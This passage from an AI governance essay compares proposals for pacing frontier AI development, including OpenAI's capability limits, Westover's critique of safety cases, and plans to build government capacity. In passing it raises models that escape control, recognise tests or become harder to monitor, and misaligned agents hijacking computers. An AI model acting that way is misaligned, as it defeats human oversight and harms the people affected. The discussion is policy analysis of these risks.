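InfoCom reports that OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Part of it is a safe-design standard, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Such a limit is a ban on anything above it, since even a developer with a flawless safety case would have to stay below it. OpenAI expects the limits to move as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

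On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described how a first limit might work. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers commit not to train beyond a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading the model's chain of thought. This is a prohibition that would lift once a safety tool exists.

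Pachocki published models' scores on OpenAI's internal code, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 and would be about 2.0 at the next stage. The first limit might naturally fall just above 0.70, but *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) notes that he named neither a figure nor a date.

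GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, had similar published perplexity scores, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the progress between them came from training done after the stage that perplexity measures. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

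OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the limits. In September it proposed international technical standards, but said these would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the November proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year.

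### Too weak, or a gift to incumbents

Some critics think Amodei's rules would leave the danger in place. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, as saying that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". Casar and Sanders answered the essay by renewing their call for a ban. The power to block training could in principle meet Yoon's objection, but its strength depends entirely on thresholds that an agency has yet to write. The pacing principle would be a de facto ban above the threshold if the agency demanded evidence of control that nobody could produce, but it would block almost no training if the agency accepted a well-written document.

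In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one as its real policy.

Bullock agrees with many of the principles and has more doubts about Anthropic. The only federal bill the company has promoted is its October draft, which contained no waiting period and let the government stop a model only by going to a judge. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

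TheBlaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that rules that slow frontier AI development may protect the companies already at the frontier, because a newcomer would find the cost of compliance harder to bear and would have less say in what the shared standards require. The article adds that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated.

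Amodei responds to the concern about cost by proposing to exempt smaller companies. His June framework applied only to developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption does not address the leading companies' influence over standards. If regulators adopt perplexity, or one company's monitoring method, as the standard, a rival with a different design must pass a test that the leaders chose. An agency with its own experts would reduce the problem, though the best-informed experts tend to have worked for those same companies.

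### Halting until the tools exist

On the day that Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, argued that rules of this kind would fail. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has in mind a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt development while they remain unconvinced. His argument runs roughly as follows:

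1. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.
2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgment, and they will face heavy pressure to let progress continue.
3. Under those conditions they will approve some dangerous models.
4. Deployment is not the only danger, and a company that waits until a model looks dangerous may stop too late.
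5. Governments should therefore slow AI development now, by rules that do not depend on judging each model.

Pressure matters because a company can try again. Suppose an auditor has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the case for an unsafe model. If the company rewrites its argument after each refusal without making the model safer, and each review is independent, the chance that at least one of five reviews goes its way is

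1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

Agreed criteria would let the auditor reject the later versions for the same reason as the first, instead of having to reconsider the question each time. Westover expects that without such criteria the result will be "safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval.

He also imagines a magic box that infallibly shows whether deploying a model would do direct harm, and argues that blocking only those deployments would still be a mistake. A thief might steal the model, or the recipe for it, from a company that never deployed it. Stopping may also take longer than expected. If a capability doubled every four months and a halt took two months to organise, the model would end up about 40 per cent past the intended limit. Rivals also find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas one that sacrifices something real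 now makes an agreement easier.

As a stopgap, Westover proposes a domestic law to slow the use of AI in AI research. The law might bar companies from using any model less than six months old, or any made after January 2026, for that research. It might instead cut the computing power they use for AI research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. He would then seek an international ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely, which is a conditional prohibition. Although he writes against safety cases, his six-month lag closely resembles Amodei's speed limit. They disagree about how long the lag should be and what should follow it, and the last row of the earlier table shows what difference the length makes.

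Amodei's main reply is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Westover answers that the United States leads China by several months, and that the true lead is larger than it seems because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. With a lead of about six months, American researchers working under his lag would have tools roughly as good as the best Chinese ones, so they would give up an advantage without falling behind at once. This answer works for a stopgap but not for a halt of several years. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, and so did the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described it as an attempt to curb China's AI. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. If no ban can be negotiated,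 Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time, which could provoke retaliation and would probably end any talks.

A halt would also postpone benefits, which for Amodei include treatments for major diseases. A lag on research use would take nothing from today's patients or customers, but an international ban would withhold any discoveries the next models might have made. Westover concedes that safety cases might hold AI back for too long and delay its benefits. That objection applies more strongly to the ban he proposes, because it has no end date.

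Amodei's opponents can cite him to argue that researchers could develop the missing tools without new frontier models. In September he described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, scientists have years of useful work to do on existing models.

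However, Pachocki expects more capable models to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests, so a method that works on today's models may fail on those. A halt would therefore give researchers time to invent tools, but they couldn't show that the tools work on the systems that worry them most. Someone would eventually have to train a somewhat stronger model to find out, so a workable ban would need a way to permit that experiment. Biologists had the same need in the 1970s, but they could test weakened bacteria in a flask. More capable AI might also help build the tools, and Westover allows that companies might do better to advance until their models can help secure their systems, and then pause. Pachocki also expects such help but thinks it is unlikely to keep pace with advances in training.

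### Building the government's capacity first

All the rules described so far need officials who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make those officials the first priority. They start from four premises. AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may well arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently if that becomes necessary.

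Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, because even libertarians would hardly let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. But they think governments predict technology badly. For example, Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. A rule that forbids any technology until somebody proves it harmless would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock object that such a rule ignores the harm regulation can do.

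Winter and Bullock would start by having the government collect more information. They would revive something like a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, under which about five companies would each have had to email officials every few months. Outside audits would come later. They would also extend whistleblower protection, which under SB 53 covers frontier company employees only if their job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Agencies would write and update the definition of a frontier model because, in Winter and Bullock's view, a fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. Their example is SB 1047, which used a threshold of $100 million. Within months, DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1.

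The word "radical" refers to the spending, which Winter and Bullock would allow almost without limit because taxpayers would bear the cost and innovation would hardly suffer. The sums under discussion are small. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year. That is $840 million over ten years, which would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than about one in 1,200.

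A lack of capacity has already weakened rules. Europe's slow appointment of enforcement authorities was one reason for the Omnibus. OpenAI's June 2026 framework would have CAISI test every frontier model before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

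However, preparation can also delay action. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive response could be necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they do not define when that point is reached. They published their essay in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident. Anyone who thinks the incident showed that such a response is now necessary will find a plan to hire experts inadequate. If the institutions take years to build, the government may not have them when it needs them.

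One reply is to set the trigger for action in advance. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours preparatory measures for now, but says that if pacing becomes necessary, policymakers should first specify the level of automation in AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, then act once a company exceeds it. This keeps the early burden light and makes it harder to postpone the decision indefinitely, though it would still require a working way to measure that automation. By November, Bullock was calling for somebody to write a strong federal bill, so he at least does not treat building capacity as a reason to delay legislation.

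### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of fundamental advances in its own training as soon as 2027. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. There is some evidence of acceleration: METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If these forecasts are right, neither the EU's standards nor a new agency's staff would be ready for the worst dangers. If they are as premature as the fears about GPT-2, taking a few years to prepare would do little harm, while an early halt would give up real benefits for nothing.

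People also disagree about whether there will be warning signs before serious failures. Tightening rules step by step works if small accidents come before large ones and somebody notices them. The Hugging Face incident was such a warning, although OpenAI was slow to trace it. Westover expects the change to serious failure to be abrupt. OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to monitor also makes it less safe to count on the next warning.

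Almost nothing is known about how auditors would behave. No American law yet gives an outside auditor the power to stop a frontier model, so nobody has seen one block a model worth billions of dollars and stand by that decision. Embedded evaluators could provide some early evidence if they were free to publish what they asked for and how the company responded.

Estimates of how long the safety science will take differ by a factor of ten or more. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would bring great progress, while Karnofsky thinks the field could easily take decades to mature if researchers work without practical experience. A two-year halt might fit within a negotiated agreement and leave most research intact, but a 30-year halt would need more inspectors, treaties and public patience than any AI proposal has yet secured. A government that adopted a halt would not know which of these lengths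 would be needed.
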